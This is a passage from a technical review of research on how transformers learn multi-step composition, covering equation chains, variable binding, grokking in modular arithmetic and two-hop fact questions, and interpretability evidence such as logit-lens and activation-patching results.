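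| Pretrained 24-layer GPT-2, 500,000 of five steps | Forward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Forward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Same | Reverse | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Plain chaining should score about 0.04 on problems with three subtrahend variables, so it can't explain the pretrained model's score of 0.97. The model must have learned something close to a correct method for forward-order problems, but it failed almost completely when all four variables were subtrahends.

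Part of the reason may be that such problems are rare. A quarter of the steps have a subtrahend variable, so about 0.4% (0.25⁴) of five-step templates have four such steps. That is roughly 100 of the original 25,000 templates, compared with nearly 1,200 that have three. As the number of five-step templates grew from 25,000 to 50,000 and then 500,000, accuracy on the all-subtrahend problems rose from 0.05 to 0.25 and then 0.47. Lin and colleagues conclude that more data does not repair the underlying flaw. But with 100 problems per score, these gains are far too large to be chance, and the results don't show where they would stop.

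Rarity doesn't fully explain the low score on all-subtrahend problems. The largest training set has about 1,950 all-subtrahend templates, more than the number of three-subtrahend templates in the smallest set. But the model trained on the largest set scores 0.47 on all-subtrahend problems, while the model trained on the smallest set scores 0.97 on three-subtrahend problems. All-subtrahend templates make up 0.4% of the five-step templates at every training set size, and that share may matter more than their number. A model that computed one step at a time should hardly need them, because subtracting a variable is the same operation whether three or four steps require it.

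A model that counts sign changes could fail in this way. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to tell whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even, and the models did poorly on totals that were rare in training. A likely reason is that attention computes the total and the MLP has to learn separately which totals are even. In a five-step chain, only the number from the first equation can be followed by four subtrahend variables, and only when all four later steps have one. A model that had learned what to do with counts of zero to three, but not four, would produce the forward-order scores in the table. This would not explain why the same model scored only 0.06 in reverse order with three subtrahend variables, and Lin and colleagues did not test the idea.

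Rarity can't explain the 12-layer model's failures, because it failed on common problems too. About 42% of four-step templates have exactly one subtrahend variable, and the model scored 0.33 on them in forward order. It scored between 0.15 and 0.35 on three-step templates with two subtrahend variables, which make up 6% of the three-step set, or about 1,560 templates. The claim that the model fell back on a shortcut is therefore much stronger for this small model, trained from scratch, than for the pretrained one.

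Premise order also affected the pretrained model much more than Lin and colleagues suggest when they call its effect minor. With three subtrahend variables, the model's accuracy fell from 0.97 in forward order to 0.35 in random order and 0.06 in reverse. Qwen2.5-1.5B did better in reverse, scoring 0.69 on the all-subtrahend problems, compared with 0.40 in forward order. Lin and colleagues count Qwen2.5-1.5B as another example of the same failure, and its scores do fall as the number of subtrahend variables grows. But it was right many times more often than chaining would be, so it must have used another method on a large share of the problems.

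### Patching a model trained on shuffled problems

Lin and colleagues looked for chaining inside the pretrained 24-layer model because the models trained from scratch were too inaccurate for this analysis. They changed the first number in three-step problems and replaced hidden states one at a time. They compared four forms of equation: number plus variable, variable plus number, variable minus number, and number minus variable.

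For the first three forms, only the states at the number tokens and at the output affected the answer, whatever the order of the premises. For number minus variable, the state at the variable's own token mattered too. The researchers conclude that the model adds the numbers directly when it can, but needs the variable's value when the variable is being subtracted.

The maps support direct addition for the first three forms, but adding the signed numbers is a correct method there. On those problems, patching can't distinguish a model that ignores subtrahends from one that uses the full parallel solution, because both do the same calculation. The result for number minus variable is evidence against the model only chaining, since chaining wouldn't use information at the variable's token. It's unclear whether that token carries the variable's value, as the researchers believe, or something the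 model uses to find the right sign. The earlier comparison, which changed the numbers but kept an intermediate value the same, could help settle this, but the patching on shuffled problems changes only the first number.

The maps also come from a different model than the one that failed. Lin and colleagues chose three-step problems because the pretrained model had trouble only with longer ones, so the maps describe a model that mostly succeeds. They are weak evidence about what the 12-layer model does when it fails.

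### Learning to follow variable names

A model with the same number of layers can learn to look up variables by name. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable equal to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last is a query for the value of one variable. For example, if k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. The model must follow up to four such links to find the answer, and many of the lines are distractors from other chains.

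The model went through three stages while training on 450,000 programs. For the first 800 steps, it guessed among the digits and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to answer with the digit in the first line, or sometimes the second. This worked fairly well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Much later, accuracy jumped again, and by the end of training it was above 99.9% on new programs.

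To see how the final model worked, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of a chain and inserted the resulting hidden states into a run on the original program. When the answer was not near the top, the digit moved from line to line along the correct chain, mainly through attention heads in layers 6 to 9. Heads in layer 11 then passed it to the output. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third links, which suggests the model reuses some components across links. The account is less complete for the longest chains, because the measured effect faded after the second link in four-link programs.

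The model also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, attention in the first layer copied that digit to the end of the input, and replacing the state there changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. The model used the general method when the shortcut would have failed. The pretrained equation model could be doing something similar, adding directly for most equations and using a different method for subtrahend variables. A model that uses a shortcut may therefore also have a general method.

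If Wu and colleagues had stopped training during the long plateau at 56%, they would have found only a shortcut, so the equation models may also have needed more training. But the task in Wu and colleagues' experiment is easier in two ways. It involves no arithmetic, and every line refers only to lines above it, so a variable's value is always available when another line uses it. The programs include irrelevant lines but don't shuffle the chain itself. One of the 24-layer equation models trained on all possible orders also got worse on new problems as training continued, which is a reason to doubt that more training alone would have been enough.

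### Why some orders are harder than others

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, studied chains that really are shuffled, though without arithmetic. The input is a list of pairs such as A→B and B→C in any order, followed by a starting token, and the model must output the token a fixed number of links further on. They calculated how far a transformer with L attention layers can follow a chain if each layer can only match neighbouring positions or positions that contain the same token. Given enough width, meaning enough numbers in each hidden state, the maximum lies between

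2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 and (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2

links, depending on the order of the pairs. With three layers, the model can always follow three links, and can follow four only in some orders.

Suppose the pairs are A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and the question starts from A. The first layer joins the two tokens of each pair. In the second layer, every position collects the contents of any earlier position with which it shares a token, so the starting token's position gets B from A→B. If C→D comes after both B→C and D→E, its position then contains B, C, D and E. In the third layer, the starting token's position matches the B at the position of C→D and reaches E. If C→D comes before one or both of its neighbours, no position contains both B and E after the second layer, and the model can only get as far as D.

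The experiments agreed well with this calculation. A three-layer model trained on four-link problems was right about 90% of the time when the third pair came after the second and fourth, and about 20% of the time otherwise. A random order meets this condition one time in three, so overall accuracy should be about 43%. Tian and colleagues report 46.1% in their main results and 35 to 40% in an appendix. The test used only pairs absent from training, so the model could not have relied on remembered links.

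The width of the hidden states also mattered. On three-link problems, a three-layer model scored 11.9% with 128 numbers per hidden state and 99.6% with 512. A four-layer model approached 100% with only 128, presumably because the extra layer let it follow one link at a time instead of storing several partial chains at once.

Given these limits, the failure on shuffled equations is probably not due to a lack of layers. Twelve layers are enough to follow the links of a five-step chain one at a time, and by the formula above they could follow 2,047 links in any order if the model were wide enough. The calculation leaves out the arithmetic that the equation model also has to do, but the ordered-premise model did the same arithmetic within 12 layers. The path-finding transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues followed names through a shuffled list with only six. No model in these experiments fully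 learned, from random weights, to combine the arithmetic with following shuffled links.

### Tests on large language models from 2024

Lin and colleagues also tested four large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training. They instructed the models to give only the answer and discarded any response that showed intermediate steps. The problems had three steps, and every intermediate value lay between 0 and 22, so the models didn't need modular arithmetic.

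GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtrahend variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with none than on three-step problems with two. The researchers repeated the test with word problems about numbers of apples. The scores below are for zero, one and two subtrahend variables:

| Model | Order | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Forward | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
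| GPT-4o | Reverse | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reverse | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The pattern resembles that of the small model, and Lin and colleagues take it as a sign that the large models rely on the same shortcut. The scores alone can't establish this, because subtracting a variable from a number could be harder for other reasons, and the researchers didn't examine the models' hidden states. Most of the scores are also well above what pure chaining would achieve by luck. Claude's drop from 0.35 to 0.05 when the order was reversed is also hard to explain by chaining, which should work equally well in both orders.

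An earlier study found a much stronger effect of order in one of the same four models. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave Qwen2.5-72B problems such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, and required an immediate answer. Reversing the lines cut accuracy from 65.2% to 14.9% on five-line problems. On four-line problems, which have as many operations as Lin and colleagues' three-step problems, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 41.9%. These problems never subtract a variable, so adding up the signed numbers would always give the right answer in either order, but whatever the model was doing depended on the order of the text.

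Yu also trained linear probes on the state at the last token of the problem. In Qwen2.5-72B, the probes recovered the starting value and the final answer but hardly any of the values in between, and Yu suggests that the model may be guessing from experience. This is weak evidence that the model never computes the intermediate values. The model could store them at earlier positions, such as the ends of the equations, where Lin and colleagues found them in the ordered-premise model. Each probe also had only 1,600 training examples for 20 possible values.

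Results differed for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose earlier training had gradually removed the written steps from school mathematics problems. Each intermediate value became readable in a deeper layer than the one before, as serial computation would predict. But this model was even more sensitive to order. When Yu reversed the lines of three-line problems, its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 13.7%, and the probes could recover only the starting value.

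## How two-step composition emerges long after the training set is fitted

The variable-tracking model of Wu and colleagues learned its general method late in training. Transformers can take much longer to learn a general method for two-hop questions, which chain two stored facts. A transformer may answer every two-hop question in its training set but hardly any new ones, then learn to answer the new ones after dozens of times as much training on the same data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking, and they first saw it in simple arithmetic.

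### Grokking in modular arithmetic

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained 2-layer transformers to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. Each number was a separate token, so a model could learn what 5 means only from the equations that contain it. They trained one model on a random half of the table for division modulo 97, about 4,700 equations. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

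The delay depended on how much of the table the model saw. When it saw a large share, its accuracy on the training equations and on new ones rose almost together. In a table that combined pairs of rearrangements of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the entries, removing another 1% lengthened the wait by 40 to 50%. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the models needed less than half as much data as with most other adjustments.

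In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens between fitting the training set and generalizing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished model treats each number as an angle, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to give each candidate answer c a score of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. This score is highest when c is the correct sum. The model adds up the scores for five values of w, which widens the gap between the correct answer and the rest.

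Once the researchers knew the model's method, they could remove those five frequencies from its output at any point in training and measure how much worse it did on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the model only memorized and did not use the frequencies. It gradually came to rely on them between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its performance on new pairs stayed poor. That performance improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

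These models never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. But the model in Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay, so weight decay isn't essential in every setting.

### Two-hop questions about 40,000 invented facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked for the same delay in chains of facts. They generated a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 atomic facts, such as "Orla's teacher is Benk", for 40,000 in total. Every entity and relation is a single token. A two-hop question is a sequence such as "Orla, teacher, landlord", and the model must output Benk's landlord, Tamsin.

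The researchers set aside 5% of the 40,000 atomic facts to appear in training only as single statements. The other 38,000 are the ID facts. Each leads to a bridge entity that has about 19 ID facts of its own, so together they yield about 720,000 two-hop facts. The training set contains all the atomic facts and a random selection of these two-hop facts. The ID test uses two-hop facts left out of that selection. The model has normally seen both halves of a test question in other two-hop facts, but never together.

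In the main run, the training set had about 274,000 two-hop facts, or 7.2 for every ID atomic fact. The model had 8 layers and started from random weights. By about 14,000 steps, it answered over 99% of the training items correctly, both atomic and two-hop, but its accuracy on the ID test had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. That is a little over 20 passes through the data to fit the training set and more than 1,000 to generalize. Even after two million steps, the model had not learned to answer questions built from the facts set aside.

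High accuracy is stronger evidence of an intermediate step here than it was for equation chains, which a model can solve without computing the intermediate values. The facts are random, so only Benk connects Orla to Tamsin. A model that ignored Benk and guessed among the known landlords would be right about once in 200 attempts. To answer nearly all new questions, a model needs some internal equivalent of the bridge entity.

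The delay also appeared in larger models, though they needed fewer training steps. When the researchers gave each entity a two-token name and let up to 40 entities share a first or last name, generalization took longer but still occurred every time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with another 8-layer model, which again fitted the training set quickly and succeeded on new ID questions only later.

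Two-hop examples in the training set are essential. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a smaller network of 200 entities and 20 relations. When they trained their model only on atomic facts, it failed on every kind of two-hop question.

### Why the mix of facts affects the speed

Wang and colleagues define φ as the ratio of two-hop facts in the training set to ID atomic facts. The model generalized sooner when φ was higher. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% on the ID test before it had finished fitting the training set, so the delay that defines grokking had almost disappeared.

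Raising φ also enlarges the training set, and earlier work had explained grokking by the size of the training set. To separate the two effects, the researchers fixed φ at 9 and varied the number of entities. Adding entities adds facts of both kinds, but the gap between fitting and generalizing, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the data, not its size, determines whether and how fast a model groks.

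The experiment rules out size alone, but the speed could still depend on the share of possible chains in the training set, as it depended on the share of the table in the arithmetic experiments. With 20 facts per entity, the training set contains every ID two-hop fact once φ reaches about 19, so the model sees about 38% of them at a φ of 7.2 and about 95% at a φ of 18. Adding entities while holding φ fixed also holds this share fixed. Giving each entity 40 facts while keeping φ at 9 would halve the share and test whether the speed depends on φ or on the share, but Wang and colleagues kept the number at 20 throughout.

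### The two lookups inside the model

To find out how the model answers, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching on 300 training questions, with φ at 9. They changed one token of a question at a time, for example replacing "teacher" with a relation that leads to a different answer. They then patched the resulting state into the model's run on the original question and counted how often the answer changed.

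After grokking, the model answers "Orla, teacher, landlord" in two stages:

1. The layers up to layer 5 look up Orla's teacher. The result, Benk, is in the hidden state at the token "teacher", the first position from which the model can see both Orla and the relation.
2. At the token "landlord", the state after layer 5 still mainly represents the word "landlord". Changing Orla or "teacher" has no effect on it, so the model has not yet started the second lookup.
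3. The layers above layer 5 combine Benk with "landlord" and retrieve Tamsin, which the model outputs.

The model can't look up the second relation until it has identified Benk, which happens in the middle layers. The upper layers then need their own copy of the fact that Tamsin is Benk's landlord. The lower layers stored this fact first, but information can't flow back down to them.

The logit lens showed Benk at the token "teacher" throughout grokking, even while the model still failed on new questions. The atomic fact begins with the same two tokens as the question, and the model has learned to output Benk immediately after them. Because a transformer's state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, its state at "teacher" is the same whether or not "landlord" follows. Finding Benk there therefore shows that the model has learned the first fact, but not that it uses that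 fact to answer the two-hop question.

Replacing that state had little effect on the answer when the model had just fitted its training set, but a much larger effect after grokking. The word "landlord" also became easier to read at its own position in layer 5. Wang and colleagues infer that the second lookup forms gradually in the upper layers. Before that, the model had probably memorized the answer to each three-token question without going through the bridge entity.

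These results show that the answer depends on the state at "teacher", but they don't show that it depends on Benk in particular. The first patching maps of the equation model had the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the intermediate value the same, as in the later equation experiment. Suppose the network also includes the fact that Ivo's brother is Benk. The experimenter copies the layer-5 state at "brother" from that fact to "teacher" in the question about Orla. If the upper layers need only the identity of the bridge entity, the answer should still be Tamsin.

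Early in training, this swap usually led to a wrong answer. Its success rate rose at about the same time as accuracy on new ID questions. Random noise in the same place damaged the answers, which shows that the model was using the state. The state at "teacher" therefore seems at first to represent the particular combination "Orla's teacher", and only later to represent Benk in the same form whichever fact leads to him. This would explain why the model can then answer new questions, since what it learned from "Ivo, brother, landlord" would also work for "Orla, teacher, landlord". The similar timing doesn't establish whether the change in the state caused the rise in accuracy or the reverse.

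### Why the general method eventually wins

A model that has memorized its training set makes almost no errors there, so it isn't obvious why further training should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an answer based on weight decay. Training with weight decay minimizes

prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

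where α sets the strength of the decay. Even when every answer is right, a model can lower the first term by making its correct logits larger, which normally takes larger weights and so raises the second term. A circuit, meaning a part of the network that carries out one method, is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Shifting the work from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one lowers the total, so training continues to move in that direction after the model has fitted the data.

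Grokking then requires two circuits that both fit the training set, with the general one more efficient but slower to learn. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows because each new example needs more storage, while the general circuit already covers the new examples. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and tested two consequences. A network that had grokked went back to memorizing when they continued its training on a much smaller dataset. When the dataset was close to the critical size, a network improved late but only to 83% accuracy.

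Wang and colleagues apply this to stored facts by counting how many each circuit needs. If there are A atomic facts, a memorizing circuit stores all of them plus φA two-hop facts, which makes (1 + φ)A. The two-stage circuit stores the atomic facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as a second hop. It never needs more than 2A. For 100 atomic facts, all of them ID, the numbers are:

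| φ | Two-hop facts in training | Stored by memorizing | Stored by the two-stage circuit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 3.6 | 360 | 460 | 200 |
| 7.2 | 720 | 820 | 200 |
| 18 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 200 |

At φ = 0.5, the two-stage circuit may offer no advantage, because 50 two-hop facts can involve 50 different second hops. At φ = 18, memorizing takes more than nine times as much storage as the circuit. Doubling the number of entities at a fixed φ doubles the number of facts each method must store, so the ratio stays the same, which fits the finding that size alone made no difference. In modular addition, the general method needs the same storage regardless of the number of training equations, so a larger training set does favor it over memorizing. Both findings are consistent with training favoring the method that needs less storage.

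Two further results support this explanation. The stronger the weight decay, the sooner the model grokked. Larger models, which have more room to memorize, also switched to the general method, so a lack of storage is probably not the reason. But the number of facts is only a stand-in for the size of the weights, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how efficient the two circuits were. The count also doesn't predict how long the switch takes. The two-stage circuit stores fewer facts as soon as φ exceeds 1, yet at φ = 7.2 the model still needed 50 times as many steps to generalize as to memorize.

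### Does the circuit depend on grokking?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, argue that the long wait is often unnecessary and that a late rise in accuracy can be misleading. They used a network of facts of the same size, with φ = 18, but trained a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can eventually answer questions built from the facts set aside, and they studied grokking on these questions. Their model fitted its training set by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, the logit lens began to show the correct bridge entity for the new questions, but the answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

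They then trained another model with extra two-hop examples, each pairing one of the set-aside facts with an ordinary ID fact. Each set-aside fact now appeared during training in every position where the test needed it. Within 300,000 steps, the logit lens showed the correct bridge entity in the middle layers whenever this model answered a test question correctly. He and colleagues conclude that models with and without grokking follow the same path on ID questions. On their account, the path forms early, and grokking slowly connects more facts to it.

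This conflicts less with the earlier results than the title suggests. At φ = 18, the standard transformer of Wang and colleagues also generalized to new ID questions with almost no delay. Both studies therefore indicate that enough two-hop examples can replace the extra training. Both results also count against the broader claim by Wang and colleagues that transformers acquire this skill robustly only through grokking. But the result from He and colleagues doesn't show that the models Wang and colleagues trained at lower φ already used the path before grokking, when patching showed that the bridge state had little influence on the answer. The evidence for identical paths comes from the logit lens, which can show a bridge entity that the model doesn't use. He and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to standard transformers.

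The other main result is that a model's accuracy can rise late without the circuit. When the extra examples used the set-aside facts only as second hops, accuracy on the test questions again rose long after the model had fitted its training set. But when the model answered correctly, the logit lens did not reveal the bridge entity in the middle layers. The logit lens can miss information, so this alone would be weak evidence that the circuit was absent, but the model also behaved differently when it had to learn something new.

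For that test, the researchers continued training the models on 2,000 new atomic facts, 8,000 old ones, and the two-hop questions that the old facts support. Models with a readable bridge entity could often use a new fact immediately as the first hop of a chain. They failed when the new fact was the second hop, even though they had found the right bridge entity. The model without a readable bridge entity memorized the new facts but did not learn to chain them with old ones. A late rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to compose facts. Even the models with a readable bridge entity had learned something narrower than a general rule.

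### Raising the ratio in a Wikipedia dataset

Collections of real facts usually contain few chains compared with single facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to correct this in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia in which φ, the ratio of two-hop to atomic facts, is only about 0.5. They show that writing more questions about the same facts can't raise φ very far, because in a large random network φ can't exceed the average number of facts per entity. They therefore had language models generate new facts as well as new questions.

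The researchers used comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, and composition questions, which chain facts as in the experiments above.

| Question type | Original atomic and inferred facts | After additions | New φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120 and 60 | 1,000 and 8,000 | 8 |
| Composition | 200 and 100 | 800 and 5,000 | 6.25 |

They trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model from random weights for up to about 300,000 steps, with the facts reduced to short triplets such as "Paris, country, France". On comparison questions, it scored 100% on ID items and 96% on OOD items, whose facts had never appeared in a training question. A GPT-2 trained without the additions scored 59% on the OOD items, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. With full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of triplets, the model learned more slowly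 and improved only modestly on OOD items.

These results show that adding data helped, but they don't isolate the effect of φ, because the comparison set also grew from 180 items to 9,000 and included many more facts. The scores are also the best of three runs, although Abramov and colleagues put the variation at only one or two percentage points. They left the search for a two-stage circuit in the hidden states to later work.

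Some of the generated facts added to the data were false. Abramov and colleagues report that moderate amounts of false data could even improve generalization, since a model can learn how facts combine whether or not they are true. But they warn that false facts could displace correct ones, which would be unacceptable in medicine or law.

On composition questions, the model reached 93% accuracy on ID items. Some of its errors came from inconsistent answers in the dataset, which gives one person's nationality as "English" and another's as "France". On OOD items, it scored 7%, compared with 3% for the model trained without the additions, and its accuracy did not improve late in training.

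## Why composition fails for facts never used in a chain, and what repairs it

The two-stage method that emerges through grokking works only for facts that appeared in chains during training. Wang and colleagues kept some facts out of the training chains, and on questions that chain two of these facts, accuracy was still zero after two million training steps. Changing the number of entities or φ, the ratio of two-hop to atomic facts, made no difference.

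### Why the second lookup fails

Suppose that "Orla's teacher is Benk" and "Benk's landlord is Tamsin" each appeared in training only as single statements. Given "Orla, teacher, landlord", the model's lower layers should retrieve Benk and keep "landlord" for later layers to process. Wang and colleagues checked the layer-5 states for such questions and found both Benk and "landlord" in the right places, just as for facts that had been used in chains, so the failure must come after layer 5.

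The layers above it have to retrieve Tamsin using only what their own weights store. When a training question uses a fact as its second hop, training builds a copy of that fact in the upper layers. A fact that appears only as a single statement never needs an upper copy, because the lower layers can complete the statement alone. The model can therefore name Benk's landlord when asked directly but not in the middle of a chain. More training doesn't help, because the model already answers every training question correctly without the missing copies.

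### Why comparison succeeds

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on questions that need two facts but don't need them in sequence. They randomly gave each of 1,000 entities one of 20 values for each of 20 attributes, such as age, and set aside 10% of the 20,000 facts. Given "age, Orla, Ivo", the model had to output whether Orla was younger than, older than or the same age as Ivo. With φ at 7.2, it again learned to answer new questions only long after it had fitted the training set, but this time it also succeeded on the set-aside facts.

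The logit lens and activation patching showed that the lower layers look up Orla's age at the token "Orla" and Ivo's age at the token "Ivo". At the token "age", the model prepares the three possible answers, and the upper layers compare the two ages and select one of the answers. Because neither lookup depends on the other, both can use the lower layers, which store every fact, including those set aside. This probably also explains why the Wikipedia model of Abramov and colleagues did well on OOD comparison questions but not on OOD composition questions.

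In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' attribute values and included only comparisons between those entities and others. The model then had to compare two entities whose values it had never seen. It scored 99.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at most 37.3% with the facts in their prompts. The trained model could also give most of the missing values when asked directly. Its lower layers had therefore learned facts that no training example stated, because those facts helped to predict the comparisons.

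### Testing each hop separately

If the upper layers lack only the second fact, a set-aside fact should still work as the first hop. The composition test of Wang and colleagues couldn't show this because both facts in each OOD question were unfamiliar. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, separated the two cases. They used the same number of facts, a φ of 7.2 and a similar 8-layer model, and wrote 3,000 test questions of each of four types:

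| First fact | Second fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training chains | Used in training chains | Learned well after the training set |
| Seen only singly | Used in training chains | Learned later still |
| Used in training chains | Seen only singly | Not learned |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Not learned |

Training thus had three stages. The model first memorized the training set, then answered new questions about facts that had appeared in training chains, and finally answered questions whose first hop was a fact that had never appeared in one. The researchers continued some runs for three weeks to observe the last stage.

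An experiment by Ye and colleagues showed that a model's ability to use a fact in a chain depends on the fact's position in the training chains. They chose some facts and removed every training question that used them as the second hop, but kept the questions that used them as the first. The model then failed on test questions that needed these facts as the second hop, while its accuracy on other questions didn't change. Stating the same facts individually in the training set did not help. The model also learned to use facts as second hops sooner when they appeared more often in that position during training. These results are what we would expect if the model stored facts separately in its lower and upper layers, although the experiment doesn't show where the facts are stored.

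Three-hop questions followed the same pattern. In a network of 1,000 entities with 20% of the facts set aside, the model learned to use one of those facts in the first position but not in the second or third.

### How the model represents the bridge entity

The late success with unfamiliar first facts needs its own explanation, because the lower layers store those facts early in training. Ye and colleagues found that they could often read the bridge entity with the logit lens before the model could use it. During the second stage, when questions with an unfamiliar first fact still failed, the right entity was readable at layer 5 in 81.3% of cases, compared with 98.8% for familiar facts. They describe this as no significant difference; the gap is real, but too small to account for the failure. When they inserted the state into another question and let the later layers process it before reading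 it, the figures were 98.6% for unfamiliar facts and 99.9% for familiar ones.

The state's direction changed more than its readability. Ye and colleagues collected the layer-5 states from questions that lead to the same bridge entity, such as those beginning "Orla, teacher" and "Ivo, brother", which both lead to Benk. They compared these states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For familiar facts, the similarity rose along with accuracy on new questions. States from set-aside facts joined the same cluster later, as accuracy with unfamiliar first facts rose. This fits the swaps by Zhang and colleagues, in which states for the same bridge entity became interchangeable as the model generalized. Once the upper layers have learned to find the landlord from one representation of Benk, they can do so for any first fact that produces this representation.

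Changes to the training data support the idea that the clustering causes the success, which the timing alone doesn't show. The state at "teacher" is the same in a single statement as in a chain, so single statements of familiar facts can shape the state that the chain uses. When Ye and colleagues removed those statements, the model never learned to use a set-aside fact as the first hop. It also failed when they set aside 50% or 70% of the facts, although it succeeded at 20%. Similar states are not enough, however. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the states for familiar facts clustered long before the model could answer new questions about them, presumably because it still had to learn the second lookup.

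A model can evidently use a bridge entity that it can't output as a word, which is a reason for caution with the logit lens. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on two-hop questions and on single statements of the set-aside facts, but not on single statements of the familiar facts. At first, the model could complete some of these missing statements, which suggests that it represented the bridge entity in a form it could also output. It then lost this ability while its accuracy on two-hop questions kept rising.

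Ye and colleagues call the success with unfamiliar first facts "illusory" because it depends on this overlap between statements and questions. That seems too harsh, since the model finds the right bridge entity and uses it to reach the right answer. But the overlap does explain why the success is limited to the first hop. A single statement about Benk's landlord trains the model to start from the word "Benk", but the second hop of a question has to start from a hidden state.

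### Adding identity facts to the training data

Some repairs change only the training data. The most direct is to include questions that use each set-aside fact as the second hop. This worked for He and colleagues in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, but it requires at least one such question for every fact. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried a less demanding addition. For every bridge entity, they added an example whose input and correct output are both that entity, such as "Benk" followed by "Benk".

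Their task was much simpler than the random network of Wang and colleagues. Subjects, bridge entities and answers came from three separate sets, and the training data contained single facts but no two-hop questions. They defined complexity as the number of different first relations, which is also the number of possible answers for each subject. At complexity 1, with the identity examples, three 12-layer models in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly. When they kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share they kept.

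To explain this, they analyzed a one-layer model that gives every token equal attention. Each token has a fixed score for every possible output, and the model adds these up. Its score for Tamsin is therefore

score(Tamsin) = W(Orla, Tamsin) + W(teacher, Tamsin) + W(landlord, Tamsin),

where W is the table of scores. In the trained model, the relations mostly determine whether the output is a bridge entity or an answer, so the choice of Tamsin over other answers depends on Orla's own scores. No training example pairs Orla with Tamsin, but the identity examples create an indirect link:

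1. The single fact about Benk gives him a high score for Tamsin, and the identity example gives him a high score for Benk.
2. The single fact about Orla gives her a high score for Benk.
3. Training favors score tables with a simple shared structure, in technical terms a small nuclear norm. The simplest table that fits the data reuses Benk's pattern for Orla, so she also gets a raised score for Tamsin.

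Lin, Chen and Xu proved that at complexity 1, with enough entities, such a model answers every two-hop question correctly if it trains on identity examples and gets them all wrong if it doesn't.

This solution is a shortcut because it links Orla to Tamsin without first finding Benk. It works at complexity 1 because Orla has only one possible answer. Suppose instead that Orla's teacher rents from Tamsin and her doctor from Wren, while Ivo's teacher rents from Wren and his doctor from Tamsin. The model can answer both questions about Orla correctly only if the score "teacher" gives Tamsin minus the score it gives Wren is larger than the same difference for "doctor". For Ivo, it must be smaller. No fixed set of scores can satisfy both conditions.

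A full transformer can do more than add scores, but its accuracy fell in much the same way. As complexity rose from 1 to 9, the accuracy of the one-layer model and the standard GPT-2 declined together, and the three newer designs declined too. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. With these settings, the model's states for "Orla, teacher" also moved closer to its states for "Benk", which may mean it had begun to use the bridge entity. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a few examples.

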